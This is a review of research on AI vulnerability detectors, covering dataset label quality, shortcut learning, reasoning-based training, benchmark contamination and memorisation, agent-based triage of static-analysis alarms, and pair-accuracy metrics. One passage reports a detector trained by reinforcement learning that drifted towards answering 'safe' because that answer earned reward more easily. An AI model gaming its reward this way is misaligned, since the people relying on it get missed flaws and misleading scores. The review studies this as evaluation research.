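Of the detectors compared, the one trained on BigVul scored highest on its own dataset's test and lowest on real code from outside it. The other four models trained on BigVul did no better, with accuracies between 0.496 and 0.519 on the real examples. A difference in programming language doesn't explain this, because BigVul is mostly C and C++ code and its detector scored only 0.517 on BenchVul's C and C++ functions. Li and colleagues conclude that the model learned peculiarities of the dataset, which is plausible since three-quarters of the changes labeled as fixes didn't fix a vulnerability.

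PrimeVul's detector also did badly on the real examples, at 0.545, but it reached 0.740 on C and C++. Though most of PrimeVul's labels are correct, its vulnerabilities are mostly memory errors, while those in the real examples are mostly web flaws. The gap therefore looks like ordinary distribution shift, which a user could have predicted by looking at what the dataset contains. Li and colleagues attribute the gaps in general to data quality, an explanation that fits BigVul better than PrimeVul.

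Cleaner labels seem to help most when many of the labels are wrong. On C and C++, accuracy rises from 0.563 after training on VulnPatchPairs, where 36% of the fixes are genuine, to 0.746 after training on CVEfixes, where 52% are. Training on TitanVul, where 94% are genuine, adds less than four more points. The number of pairs may matter too, since SafeCoder has only about 1,200.

Surprisingly, most detectors scored higher on the outside test, BenchVul, than on their own. The detector trained on TitanVul scored 0.590 on its own test and 0.881 on BenchVul. The likely reason is that BenchVul is easier, since it contains only flaws that a reviewer could see in one function. The datasets' own test splits contain whatever programmers happened to fix, including flaws like CVE-2024-41010, whose cause lies in another file. For a team planning to scan ordinary code, 0.590 is probably the better guide.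 The real examples in BenchVul come from the same seven public collections that make up TitanVul. Li and colleagues removed the functions that appeared in both, but BenchVul's code may still come from projects and periods similar to those of the training code.

The results changed considerably between versions of the study. In the earlier version, UniXcoder, a small code model, fell from 0.776 on BigVul's own test to 0.519 on BenchVul when trained on BigVul, and from 0.713 to 0.607 when trained on CVEfixes. In the latest version, the BigVul-trained model scores 0.667 on BigVul's own test and again 0.519 on BenchVul's real examples, but the CVEfixes-trained model rises from 0.512 to 0.766. The drop for BigVul is therefore a robust finding, while the ranking of the datasets in the middle is less certain. The revision also reduced the ratio between the most common and the rarest of the dangerous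 weaknesses from 166:1 to 130:1.

### What cleaner and synthetic data add

To make TitanVul, Li and colleagues had language models judge whether each code change was a security fix. A model in the role of auditor assessed the change, a critic challenged the assessment, and a third instance weighed both and scored the change from 0 to 3. In one case, the auditor accepted a change as the fix for a use-after-free. The critic objected that the change only converted a value to another type and couldn't affect when memory was freed. The third instance scored it 1, meaning unclear. The process left 38,548 vulnerable functions paired with their fixes, and six researchers who checked 400 of the pairs found 94% valid.

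The team then added synthetic training data consisting of 100 vulnerable functions and their fixes for each of the 25 weaknesses. Accuracy rose from 0.881 to 0.932 on BenchVul's real examples and from 0.785 to 0.888 on its synthetic ones. The largest gains were for rare weaknesses. The score for detecting passwords and keys written into the program rose from 0.587, not much better than guessing, to 0.863.

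That last gain is less impressive than it looks because the detector may have learned patterns specific to the generator. BenchVul has no real examples of this weakness, so the test functions came from the same generation process as the new training functions. The gain on real code doesn't have this problem, but it amounts to only about 19 more correct answers on 380 functions, counting the fixed versions. Invented examples seem to help, but the test is too small and narrow to tell how much they would help on a company's own code.

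All these detectors are small, the largest being Llama-3.2-3B with about 3 billion weights. It did worse than the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model when both trained on TitanVul (0.809 against 0.881 on real examples), though the comparison isn't entirely fair because Qwen could read up to 4,096 tokens of each function and Llama only 1,024. CodeBERT, an older model limited to 512 tokens, scored 0.500 after training on TitanVul, so it had learned nothing usable.

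Li and colleagues also tested two much larger models on BenchVul without fine-tuning them. On the real examples, GPT-4.1 scored between 0.62 and 0.66, depending on the prompt, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet between 0.59 and 0.65. A specialised model a tiny fraction of their size did far better. The two large models date from 2025 and had to judge each function in isolation, so the comparison is a poor guide to what an agent built on a current model can do.

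### Detectors that flag the fix

The accuracy of the labels matters, but so does the choice of safe examples. Li and colleagues trained detectors on two more datasets, ReVeal and Real-Vul, whose safe examples are other functions from the same project instead of fixed versions of the vulnerable ones. Detectors trained on ReVeal scored between 0.75 and 0.80 on its own test, and those trained on Real-Vul scored above 0.96 on its test. On BenchVul, all of them scored between 0.41 and 0.51. They had apparently learned what kind of function tends to have flaws, which doesn't help them decide whether a particular function has one.

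Huang and colleagues designed an experiment to study this problem, which they call the Semantic Trap. They combined C and C++ code from DiverseVul, PrimeVul and CVEfixes into two datasets that contain the same vulnerable functions, about 24,700 in total. The safe examples are the patched versions of those functions in one dataset and unrelated normal functions in the other. They fine-tuned five open models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, each with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters, on each dataset.

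They also trained each model in two ways, once to give only a verdict and once to write out its reasoning first. For the second, the model imitated explanations by a stronger model such as GPT-5.4, which had been told the right answer, the weakness category and the programmer's description of the change. The table shows the lowest and highest results among the five models. "False alarms" is the share of safe functions flagged.

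| Safe examples in training | Safe examples in test | Recall, verdict only | False alarms, verdict only | Recall, with reasoning | False alarms, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Unrelated | 80–85% | 22–30% | 45–67% | 21–30% |
| Unrelated | Patched | 97–98% | 94–95% | 46–69% | 40–65% |
| Patched | Patched | 57–78% | 46–68% | 46–60% | 41–54% |
| Patched | Unrelated | 60–82% | 63–83% | 46–61% | 48–56% |

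Detectors that gave only a verdict and had trained on vulnerable functions alongside unrelated code scored well on a test of the same kind, but they flagged 94–95% of patched functions. They are therefore useless to a developer who has just fixed a flaw. Their F1 on the patched test was still about 0.72, the same as a detector would get by flagging everything.

Memorisation may have contributed to this result. The two datasets share their vulnerable functions, yet the same models caught 97–98% of them in the patched test and only 80–85% in the unrelated one. Huang and colleagues may have split the datasets separately, so that many vulnerable functions in the patched test had been in the models' training data. If so, the models were partly recognising functions they had memorised, and flagged the patched versions as near-copies. They would still have failed to notice the fix, but the result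 would be weaker evidence of how these detectors treat patches to code they have never seen.

Training detectors on vulnerable functions and their patched versions doesn't solve the problem. These detectors were slightly better at telling the two apart, but without reasoning they flagged 63–83% of ordinary functions as vulnerable. Their training had not included ordinary functions labeled safe.

Training with reasoning cut false alarms on patched code from 94–95% to 40–65%, but recall fell by nearly as much. The gap between the shares of vulnerable and patched functions that a detector flags shows whether it recognizes the flaw. For detectors trained against unrelated code, that gap was 2 to 3 percentage points without reasoning and 3 to 6 with it. So most of the reduction in false alarms came from flagging fewer functions overall, and only a little from better distinguishing vulnerable code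 from patched code.

A different test gives better evidence that reasoning makes models rely less on shortcuts. Huang and colleagues rewrote the test functions in seven ways that don't change the program's behaviour, such as renaming the function, inserting code that never runs or adding comments. The verdict-only models' F1 dropped by 3.9 to 7.2 points. With reasoning, F1 mostly dropped by about one point or less, and sometimes rose slightly.

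The researchers also checked whether detectors' accuracy depends on how much code the patch changed. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B was right 54% of the time on nearly identical pairs and 64% of the time on pairs whose versions differed most. The researchers interpret this result cautiously because the correlation across all pairs was very weak and small changes are harder for anyone to judge. The reasoning models' accuracy showed no clear dependence on the size of the change, but they may have scored too low for one to appear.

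### A detector trained to reason

Reasoning training worked much better for Nie, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VulnLLM-R*. They built their detector, also called VulnLLM-R, from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model with 7 billion weights. Two larger open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, served as teachers and judged every training function eight times. The team kept only reasoning that reached the right verdict, preferring the shortest. When all the attempts failed, the team gave the teachers written advice on that weakness and had them try again. For path traversal, for example, in which an attacker tricks a program into opening files outside a permitted folder, the advice was to check how the code cleans up the path. This recovered about 30% more training data. In the last stage, the team trained the small model on shortened versions of the reasoning.

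The team's earlier training on the original PrimeVul data gave poor models, because labels were wrong and many functions lacked the context needed to judge them. For example, PrimeVul labelled a function from a graphics library as fixed, although the patch came from an intermediate change that had introduced another recorded flaw, CVE-2016-10166. The models also learned shortcuts when patched functions were the only safe examples, so the team added ordinary functions. Huang and colleagues' table supports that choice.

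To test generalisation, Nie and colleagues left six weakness categories out of the fine-tuning data for Python and 14 for C and C++. They also tested on Java, which was not in the fine-tuning data. They compared the finished model with one trained to give verdicts without reasoning and one trained on the teachers' unfiltered reasoning. The figures are F1 scores.

| Model | Python, all | Python, unseen weaknesses | C, all | C, unseen weaknesses | Java |
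|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulnLLM-R | 0.723 | 0.719 | 0.737 | 0.776 | 0.870 |
| Verdict only | 0.797 | 0.497 | 0.784 | 0.683 | 0.727 |
| Raw reasoning | 0.675 | 0.580 | 0.570 | 0.359 | 0.690 |

The verdict-only model scored higher than VulnLLM-R on the full Python and C tests, but its score fell by 0.30 on unseen Python weaknesses and 0.10 on unseen C ones. Choosing a model by the full-test scores alone would miss this drop. VulnLLM-R's score barely changed in Python and rose slightly in C. The model trained on raw reasoning fell furthest in C, so the steps a model learns to write out have to be correct.

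The Java result needs more caution. All the Java functions come from Juliet, a suite of artificial test programs, and the C and C++ part of Juliet was in the training data. The team removed comments and telltale names, but the detector had still been trained on the same style of artificial program. Qwen2.5's pretraining data also very probably included plenty of Java, so the language was missing only from the fine-tuning data. The result is good evidence that the detector can learn a type of flaw in one language and recognise it in another, but weak evidence of how well it would work on a real company's Java code.

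The unseen weaknesses are a somewhat better test, but a limited one. The whole Python test has 142 functions across 24 categories, so the six unseen categories probably account for a few dozen functions, and a difference of 0.004 is too small to be meaningful. An unseen category can also have a close relative in the training data, because the CWE list contains both broad and narrow versions of the same weakness.

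Nie and colleagues then tested VulnLLM-R on whole projects. They built it into an agent that could look up other functions, trained it further on examples of that work, and ran it on five projects from a competition held by DARPA, the US defence research agency. On one project, the remote-desktop program FreeRDP, the agent flagged 1,834 of 3,347 functions when it ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and raised 1,057 false alarms when it ran on OpenAI's o3. VulnLLM-R had the lowest false-alarm rate of the three and found a comparable number of flaws overall. It did worse on the web server Nginx, where some flaws involve functions far apart in the program. The team also reports finding 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities in current versions of five popular projects.

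### Data, size and training objective

Bad data explains the worst failures. When Li and colleagues kept the model the same and changed only the dataset, accuracy on C and C++ rose from 0.517 with BigVul to 0.782 with TitanVul. Changing the model did not fix the poor results with BigVul. Poorly chosen safe examples are also a data problem, because even a dataset with perfectly accurate labels can train a detector to recognise the wrong thing.

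Wrong labels can't fully explain the low accuracy, though. If 40% of the pairs in Huang and colleagues' patched dataset were not security fixes, the rate that auditors found in DiverseVul, a perfect detector would have to guess on those pairs and get the rest right, for an accuracy of about 80%. The models that trained and tested on patched pairs scored between 52% and 58%. Some of the remaining gap must come from flaws that nobody could see within one function, and some from what the models failed to learn.

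Model size made little difference within the range tested. When Nie and colleagues repeated their training with a 32-billion-weight model, more than four times the size of the original, F1 rose by 0.02 in Python and 0.08 in C and C++, and stayed the same in Java. Switching instead to Qwen3-8B, a newer model of nearly the original size, raised F1 by 0.07 in Python and 0.05 in C and C++. Neither test covered models hundreds of times larger, which learned about vulnerabilities from far more than one dataset.

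The training objective seems to matter most once the data is clean. When Nie and colleagues rewarded only the verdict, their model scored 0.22 lower than VulnLLM-R on unseen Python weaknesses and 0.09 lower on unseen C ones. Huang and colleagues gained much less from reasoning, for at least two plausible reasons. Their labels were noisier, and their teacher model already had the answer when it wrote its explanations, so those explanations may not show how to find it.

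A more demanding training objective can also make detection worse. Nie and colleagues used reinforcement learning on the hardest examples and gave the top reward for both recognising a flaw and naming its category. The model began labelling more of the vulnerable code safe. The researchers suspect it had learned that "safe" was the easier answer, since reporting a flaw also meant getting the category right.

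Nobody has yet varied data quality, type of training and model size in one experiment, so any estimate of how much each contributes to the failures is approximate. Li and colleagues cleaned the data but trained their detectors only to give verdicts, while Huang and colleagues compared verdict-only training with reasoning training on data they had not cleaned. Nie and colleagues trained reasoning models on cleaner data but compared sizes only among those models, so their results don't show whether a larger verdict-only detector would have coped with the unseen weaknesses.

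## Do general-purpose models do better on code and flaws they may have seen in training?

General-purpose models such as GPT-4o and Claude were trained on a large part of the public internet. For a popular open-source program, that probably includes the code, the patches that fixed its flaws and articles explaining them. Data contamination means that test items, or their answers, were in a model's training data. A contaminated model can score well by reproducing memorized information about a flaw, so its score is a poor guide to how it would do on private code or on a flaw nobody has described.

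Contamination is a matter of degree. Llama 3.1, whose cutoff is December 2023, may have been trained on the faulty queueing code behind CVE-2024-41010, but only as ordinary kernel code, because nobody had reported the flaw yet. A model with a 2025 cutoff could also have been trained on the patch and its explanation, so it could answer a test question about the flaw from memory.

### How much leaked answers can add

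Evertz and colleagues reviewed all 72 papers on language models and security from eight leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. They looked for data leakage, which includes contamination and training on anything a user would not have in practice. Leakage was present or likely in 47 papers (65.2%). It affected all of the work in 15 of those papers and part of it in five. In the other 27, leakage was only likely, mostly because of timing. If test data was public before a model's cutoff, the model plausibly trained on it, but nobody can prove that. Only about a fifth of the 47 papers discussed the problem.

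To measure the effect, the team fine-tuned CodeT5+, a small code model, on Devign, DiverseVul and PrimeVul, holding back a fifth of each dataset for testing. They then repeated the training with some of the test data mixed in. Leaking 20% of the test data raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11, and F1 kept rising almost linearly as more leaked. Memorisation would produce roughly this result, since a model that normally gets half the answers right would gain ten points by memorising a fifth of them. In *BenchGuard*, Mahmud, Rawajfih and colleagues (2026) also found that overlap between training and test data inflated scores, and that the gain disappeared on records that did not overlap.

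Leakage into fine-tuning is close to a worst case, because CodeT5+ processed the leaked examples ten times in its last stage of training. A large model may process a given patch only once, early in training, and then trillions more words. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) tracked models through that process. Their advantage on leaked test items jumped on exposure and faded as pretraining continued. The later pretraining had not erased the information, though, because the advantage grew again, to more than two points in nearly every case, when the researchers trained the models further on specific tasks.

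### Three ways to look for contamination

Testers can compare a model's scores on flaws published before and after its training cutoff. If the model does much worse on the later ones, memory probably helped with the earlier ones. The comparison is easy to run, but the two groups may also differ in difficulty. In *JavaVulBench*, Szolnoki and Antal (2026) scored models on 200 Java methods and then on only those whose CVEs postdated each model's cutoff. GPT-4o's F1 rose from 0.488 to 0.528 and Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.444 to 0.480, while DeepSeek-V3's fell from 0.302 to 0.286. Szolnoki and Antal suggest that the older flaws were harder. With so few methods, the differences could also be due to chance, and F1 shifts with the share of vulnerable methods in each group.

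Date splits are also running short of data. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, reports stated cutoffs from June 2024 to June 2026 for models in use, with the latest belonging to Anthropic's current models. A clean test set for the newest models can therefore hold only a few months of flaws. The review found no stated cutoff for DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai or Moonshot in the sources it examined, so testers have to estimate one. Careful filtering leaves few examples even for older models. *VULPO* (2025), which presents a method for training detectors, kept only simple fixes made after the cutoffs of every model it compared, which left 31 pairs. With so few pairs, one changed verdict moves recall by about three points.

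Testing on private code avoids the date problem, since a model can't have trained on code that was never public. It also shows a company how well the model works on code like its own. But a model may score lower on private code because it lacks the memorized examples that helped it elsewhere or because the private flaws are harder, and the score alone doesn't show which. Other researchers can rarely check such a test, because publishing the code would put it into future training data.

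The third method is to test directly for memorisation. Evertz and colleagues gave seven models the first half of 100 commit messages, the notes programmers write to describe a change, from PrimeVul's projects and asked for the rest. They did the same with 100 functions. No model reproduced any of them, even when a 75% overlap in words counted as a match. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on whether flaws in third-party components are exploitable, likewise found no meaningful evidence that models had memorised the discussions behind its cases. Djiré (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, compared how eight open code models handled data they had probably seen with how they handled altered versions. The advantage on CVEfixes, a dataset that many researchers suspect has leaked into training data, was unexpectedly low.

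A model can learn an answer from a text even if it fails to recite that text. Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) showed this with maths problems in *The Illusion of Reasoning*. They trained a model on a set of test questions, then gave it the first 40% of each question and 16 attempts to complete and answer it. The model succeeded on 40% of the questions after training on the original wording, but on only 18% after training on paraphrases. Security flaws are likely to resemble the paraphrased case, because advisories, blog posts and patch notes describe the same mistake in different words.

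Lan and colleagues propose having the model answer without writing out any reasoning, then comparing its scores on the original questions and on new versions with different numbers. A model that gets the original questions right but the new ones wrong has probably memorised the answers. They built the method for numerical questions, and a vulnerable function has no numbers to swap. Contamination is also hard to detect in reasoning models. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that several standard detection methods fell to near-random guessing after brief reinforcement learning on clean data. These tests can therefore give strong evidence of contamination, but only weak evidence of its absence.

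Some probes do find evidence that models already know popular code. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites a study of SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of bugs from popular Python projects. Models could name the faulty file from the text of a bug report alone up to 76% of the time, compared with at most 53% for other projects.

### One commercial product against 100 open-source projects

The clearest test on private code comes from the Technical University of Munich and CQSE, a German software company. *Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?* (Dozono, Engesser and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 100 flaws from open-source Java projects and 35 from Teamscale, CQSE's commercial tool for monitoring code quality. Teamscale has over 1.7 million lines of code, and CQSE publishes neither the code nor its security bugs.

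For each flaw, the researchers gave the model the pre-fix version of every file that the fix changed. The model had to list any vulnerabilities and the methods (Java functions) involved. It scored a hit if it named at least one method that the fix changed. Each reported vulnerability that included none of those methods counted as a false alarm. This task is easier than searching a whole project, since someone has already picked out the right files. The scoring also understates precision a little, because a real flaw other than the recorded one counts as a false alarm.

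On average, precision fell from 56% on the open-source projects to 34% on Teamscale, and recall from 67% to 45%. F1 fell by about 20 points. The table shows F1 for each model, with the open-source flaws also split by the year of their CVE record.

| Model | Open source, all 100 | Teamscale, 35 | Open source, before 2023 | Open source, 2023 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
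| o3-mini | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.47 |

All five models did worse on Teamscale, and the drop in precision was statistically significant for all but Gemini. The date split shows the same pattern, but the evidence is much weaker, because only 19 flaws fall in the later group and only o3-mini's F1 dropped significantly. Dozono and colleagues call this result inconclusive and offer two explanations. The flawed code may have been public long before anyone recorded the flaw, and code written since 2023 may partly come from language models, which would make it look familiar to them.

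A simpler problem is that the split's boundary is too early. The earliest cutoff among the five models is October 2023, and only one of the 19 later flaws has a CVE record from 2024. The two Claude models have cutoffs in April and October 2024, so any of the 2023 records could have been in their training data. Most of the supposedly unseen flaws may have been seen, so the comparison is hardly a test of contamination.

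The gap between open-source code and Teamscale is better supported, but contamination is only one possible cause. Teamscale is a single product, and its flaws may be unusually hard to find. It also has a larger share of access-control flaws, which let people reach things they shouldn't (25 of 35 cases, compared with 46 of 100 in the open-source code). The rest in both sets are injection flaws, in which an attacker's input runs as code or commands. The difference in mix can't explain the drop by itself, because on open-source code the models caught more of the access-control flaws (72% on average) than of the injection flaws (63%).

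The two access-control groups may contain different kinds of flaws, though. Every open-source case is a path traversal, a well-documented pattern. If some of Teamscale's cases are missing permission checks, finding them requires knowing who may do what in that particular product. F1 fell by 27 points for access control and 16 for injection, which fits this explanation, although ten injection flaws from Teamscale are too few to rely on. An earlier study by Ahmed and colleagues, cited by the Munich team, compared code completion and summarisation on open and closed code, and found a significant drop on closed code for C++ but none for C#.

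For a company choosing a tool, the size of the gap matters more than its cause. Published scores from open-source code were too optimistic for Teamscale, whether the models had memorised the public flaws or were just better at handling public code. The absolute figures are out of date because newer models have long since replaced all five.

### The same flaws with the names removed

Keeping the flaw but disguising the software isolates the effect of memory more cleanly. *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 132 flaws that became public between January 2025 and March 2026. One was in Graylog, a log-management program, where an ordinary user could create an access token for an administrator's account and use it to act as the administrator. The researchers renamed the program "operations-console", rewrote the web address of the token function and disguised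 13 other identifying details. They then checked that the original attack still worked on the vulnerable version and failed on the patched one.

The researchers ran six agents on 20 of the flaws, first with the software disguised and then with its identity restored, using models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. The agents succeeded in 21.25% of attempts on the disguised software and 40.83% on the identifiable software. In about 31% of the runs with names visible, the agents drew on specific knowledge of the software. These models are far newer than the ones in the Munich study, so the effect has persisted as models have improved.

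Memorised answers probably explain only part of the difference. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked on Graylog, it mentioned known Graylog vulnerabilities in its notes but gave a placeholder instead of a real CVE number. It may have remembered that the program had a history of authorisation flaws without remembering this one. Knowing how a program organises its users, and which of its functions have caused trouble before, also helps. This knowledge distorts a benchmark but is legitimate in practice, since a team examining its own Graylog server would tell the model what the software was. A model would not know in-house software this way, so the lower figure is a better guide there. The 20 flaws were also a selected group on which agents did better than on the benchmark as a whole, so the doubling may not apply to the rest.

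### Kernel flaws before and after the cutoff

Zibaeirad and Vieira found no benefit from contamination. Their benchmark, CWE-Trace, pairs the vulnerable and patched code for 417 Linux kernel CVEs, and two reviewers checked the pairs by hand. They split the pairs into 314 from CVEs up to 2024 and 103 from 2025. They tested eight models as released and 15 variants, made by fine-tuning three models on each of five vulnerability datasets. Half of the detection prompts named the type of weakness to look for.

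The best model, CodeLlama, scored 52.1% overall, barely above the 50% that guessing would give. The eight released models averaged 44.3% on the older flaws and 44.7% on those from 2025, with refusals counted as errors. Including the related functions from other parts of the kernel or naming the weakness made little difference.

An accuracy near 50% can come from a model that is unsure about everything or from one that gives the same answer every time. To tell them apart, Zibaeirad and Vieira define a Directional Failure Index (DFI):

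DFI = TP / (TP + FN) − TN / (TN + FP)

TP and FN are the numbers of vulnerable samples the model judged correctly and incorrectly, and TN and FP are the same counts for patched samples. The index is the share of vulnerable code judged correctly minus the share of patched code judged correctly, in percentage points. A model that always answers "vulnerable" gets +100 and one that always answers "safe" gets −100. A perfect detector and random guessing between the two answers would both score near zero, so such a score shows only that the model doesn't favor either answer.

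| Model | Vulnerable code judged correctly, up to 2024 | Patched code judged correctly, up to 2024 | DFI, up to 2024 | DFI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | 97.4% | 2.6% | +94.8 | +90.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 72.8% | 29.8% | +43.0 | +27.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 29.0% | 70.4% | −41.4 | −53.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.9% | 92.4% | −85.5 | −89.3 |

DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1-mini have almost the same accuracy, but one flags nearly everything and the other misses nearly everything, so neither would be useful. For most of the models, the tendency to flag too much or too little barely changed between the older flaws and the 2025 ones. This tendency resembles the strong prior that McCoy and colleagues describe, a default answer that the code does little to change.

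Fine-tuning did change these leanings in Zibaeirad and Vieira's results, although they conclude that it can't. Llama 3.1 moved to +86.3 after training on the VDISC dataset and to −92.4 after training on PrimeVul. All five variants of a larger DeepSeek-R1 leaned towards "safe", although the 7B version as released leaned heavily the other way. Fine-tuning changed the models' default answer but didn't teach them to tell vulnerable code from patched code.

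About 60% of the older CVEs appear in at least one of the fine-tuning datasets, but the fine-tuned models gained no consistent advantage on them. Qwen3-4B, for example, improved by 33.2 points on CVEs that appear in its LineVul training data and by 36.0 points on the others. Zibaeirad and Vieira explain that two datasets can include different code for the same CVE. They traced eight CVEs in LineVul and found that its training portion included only safe functions for them, not the vulnerable ones.

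They estimate that 84% of the overlapping samples gave models no usable memory, which seems too high. The two defects behind the estimate, wrong weakness tags and LineVul's missing functions, affect at most 137 of 281 samples, or 49%. A wrong tag also doesn't stop a model from learning that a function is vulnerable.

A null result from models that can't do the task is weak evidence. Contamination inflates a score by letting a model answer some questions from memory, but these models scored little better than chance, so they had evidently remembered little that was useful. A stronger model might remember more. The eight models were mostly small. The largest with a published size had 30 billion weights, and GPT-4.1-mini was a budget version of GPT-4.1. The prompts included no worked examples and didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning, and the models had no tools. Zibaeirad and Vieira limit their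 conclusions to those conditions.

### Alarms from after the cutoff

An agent running on a stronger model did far better on recent material. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) tested whether a language model could pick out the false alarms from static-analysis tools, which scan source code for suspicious patterns without running it. These tools raise so many false alarms that developers often ignore them.

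To test performance on recent code, the researchers took five open-source C and C++ projects with security fixes from January to March 2026, 10 to 12 months after Claude Sonnet 4's training cutoff. They ran the static-analysis tool CodeQL on the versions just before the fixes and randomly selected 50 of its 804 alarms. Two experienced programmers labelled 28 of them real and 22 false. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged each alarm while running inside SWE-agent, which lets a model open files, search a project and run commands.

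The agent recognised 21 of the 22 false alarms and wrongly dismissed one real alarm, for an F1 of 95.5% with false alarms as the class to detect. The same model, given a single prompt containing the flagged file, recognised only eight of the 22 and had an F1 of 51.6%. The researchers then removed the agent's abilities one at a time.

| Set-up, all with Claude Sonnet 4 | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
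| Full agent | 96% | 95.5% |
| Without commands for checking calculations | 88% | 88.9% |
| Without access to other files | 44% | 62.5% |
| Limited to a single step | 70% | 56.3% |
| Single prompt | 68% | 51.6% |
| Single prompt with every file the agent had read | 70% | 51.6% |

The last row shows that access to the right files isn't enough. The model had the same text as the agent, but did hardly better than with the flagged file alone. The agent seems to have benefited from choosing what to read next based on what it had just found. A typical alarm flagged a variable in the video player mpv as never used. The full agent searched the file and found a use 64 lines further down, which showed that the alarm was false.

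Xiong and Zhang call this test free of contamination, which is true of the labels because the two programmers wrote them in 2026. But CodeQL scanned whole projects, all of them several years old, so Claude Sonnet 4 had probably seen earlier versions of many flagged files in training. The test shows that the agent can judge alarms nobody has judged before, but not how it would do on a private codebase with unfamiliar libraries.

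The researchers tested whether models had memorised labels from the OWASP Benchmark, a larger Java benchmark, by giving each model only a test file's name and asking whether the file was vulnerable. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.6%, the same as answering "vulnerable" every time, and the other two models did no better. On the same benchmark, the agent's aggressive filtering cut the share of sound test programs flagged from 98.3% to 6.3%, but it also dismissed 22% of the real flaws. It missed at most about 2% of the main injection flaws, such as SQL injection, but more than 75% of flaws involving weak encryption.

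### Why one test found chance and the other found 95.5%

The two studies set different tasks. A CWE-Trace question shows kernel code that may differ from its patched version by a single line, and the model has to notice whether that line is wrong. In *Sifting the Noise*, each alarm reports a specific problem at a specific place, sometimes one as simple as an unused variable. Naming the weakness didn't help the models in CWE-Trace, so a hint alone can't explain the contrast. An alarm is easier to judge because it contains a claim that someone can check by looking things up.

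Tools made the largest measured difference. On the same 50 alarms, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 68% accuracy with a single prompt and 96% as an agent, while calling every alarm real would have scored 56%. With a single prompt, the model beat that fixed answer by 12 points, which is much closer to the CWE-Trace results than the agent's 40-point margin. The models tested on kernel code could not follow a lead into another file. Some samples included related functions, but the alarm study suggests that extra text helps little unless the model can decide what to look for.

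Whether tools help also depends on the model. On the OWASP Benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 left 23.0% of the non-vulnerable programs flagged with a single prompt and 6.3% as an agent. DeepSeek Chat left 11.2% flagged with a single prompt and between 13.1% and 15.8% as an agent, depending on the agent software. Xiong and Zhang examined 145 cases that DeepSeek judged correctly with a single prompt but incorrectly inside SWE-agent. In all of them, the agent changed a correct "false alarm" verdict to "vulnerability", often because it stopped checking the original alarm and started listing other weaknesses in the file.

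## Do models that give the right verdict give the right reason?

Most of the tests described so far scored only the verdict, but a model can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a C function that reads past the end of some data when it copies an address with `strncpy`. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called the function vulnerable, but it attributed the flaw to a later `sprintf` call and described the faulty `strncpy` line as good practice. A developer who trusted that report would probably rewrite the `sprintf` call and leave the bug in place.

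A model that gives the right verdict for a bad reason can also fail on unfamiliar code. If it treats `sprintf` itself as the warning sign, for example, it fails in an in-house library that copies text through functions with other names. If it instead compares how many bytes the code writes with how many the buffer can hold, it can make the same comparison in any library whose source it can read.

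### One flaw before and after its fix

Pairs of vulnerable and patched code can show whether a model has the right reason for its verdict. A good example is CVE-2026-4747, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. The function `svc_rpc_gss_validate` checks requests from other computers. It rebuilds each request's header in a 128-byte buffer on the stack, an area of memory that also holds the address the program will return to. It writes eight four-byte fields, leaving 96 bytes, and then copies in a credential supplied by the sender. The sender also states the credential's length, and the old code checks only that this length is not zero. According to *rpcsec_gss*, the note published with the patch (Johnston, 2026), the credential can be up to 400 bytes long. An attacker can therefore write up to 304 bytes past the end of the buffer and take over the machine.

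The patch adds a test before the copy. If the length exceeds 128 − 8 × 4 = 96 bytes, the function rejects the request. The line that copies the credential is the same in both versions.

To call the old version vulnerable for the right reason, a model has to identify that the sender controls the length, that 96 bytes remain and that nothing limits the copy to 96. To call the new version safe, it has to find the added test, check its arithmetic and rule out ways around it, such as a negative length. In some programs, a length of −1 passes a "no more than 96" test and then becomes a huge number during the copy. This can't happen here because FreeBSD declares the length as an unsigned number, but the declaration is in a different file. A model that relies only on the pattern "copies network data into a fixed-size buffer" will give both versions the same answer.

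Ordinary accuracy hides this failure. A detector that always answers "vulnerable" is right about every old version and wrong about every new one, so it scores exactly 50% on any set of pairs. *MetaVul* (2026), which presents a method for building detection agents, uses a stricter measure:

pair accuracy = pairs with the vulnerable version flagged and the patched version cleared ÷ all pairs

The always-"vulnerable" detector has an accuracy of 50% but a pair accuracy of zero. A coin toss has the same accuracy but gets both halves right in 25% of pairs. If a detector flags code with probability p whichever version it sees, its expected pair accuracy is p(1 − p), which is never above 25%. If C is the share of pairs a detector gets right and R is the share it gets exactly backwards, its accuracy is ½ + ½(C − R). Pairs that get the same answer twice pull accuracy towards 50%, because one of the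 two answers is always right.

F1 makes models look even better. Across 42 combinations in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026), it was 0.29 to 0.59 higher than pair accuracy on the same answers.

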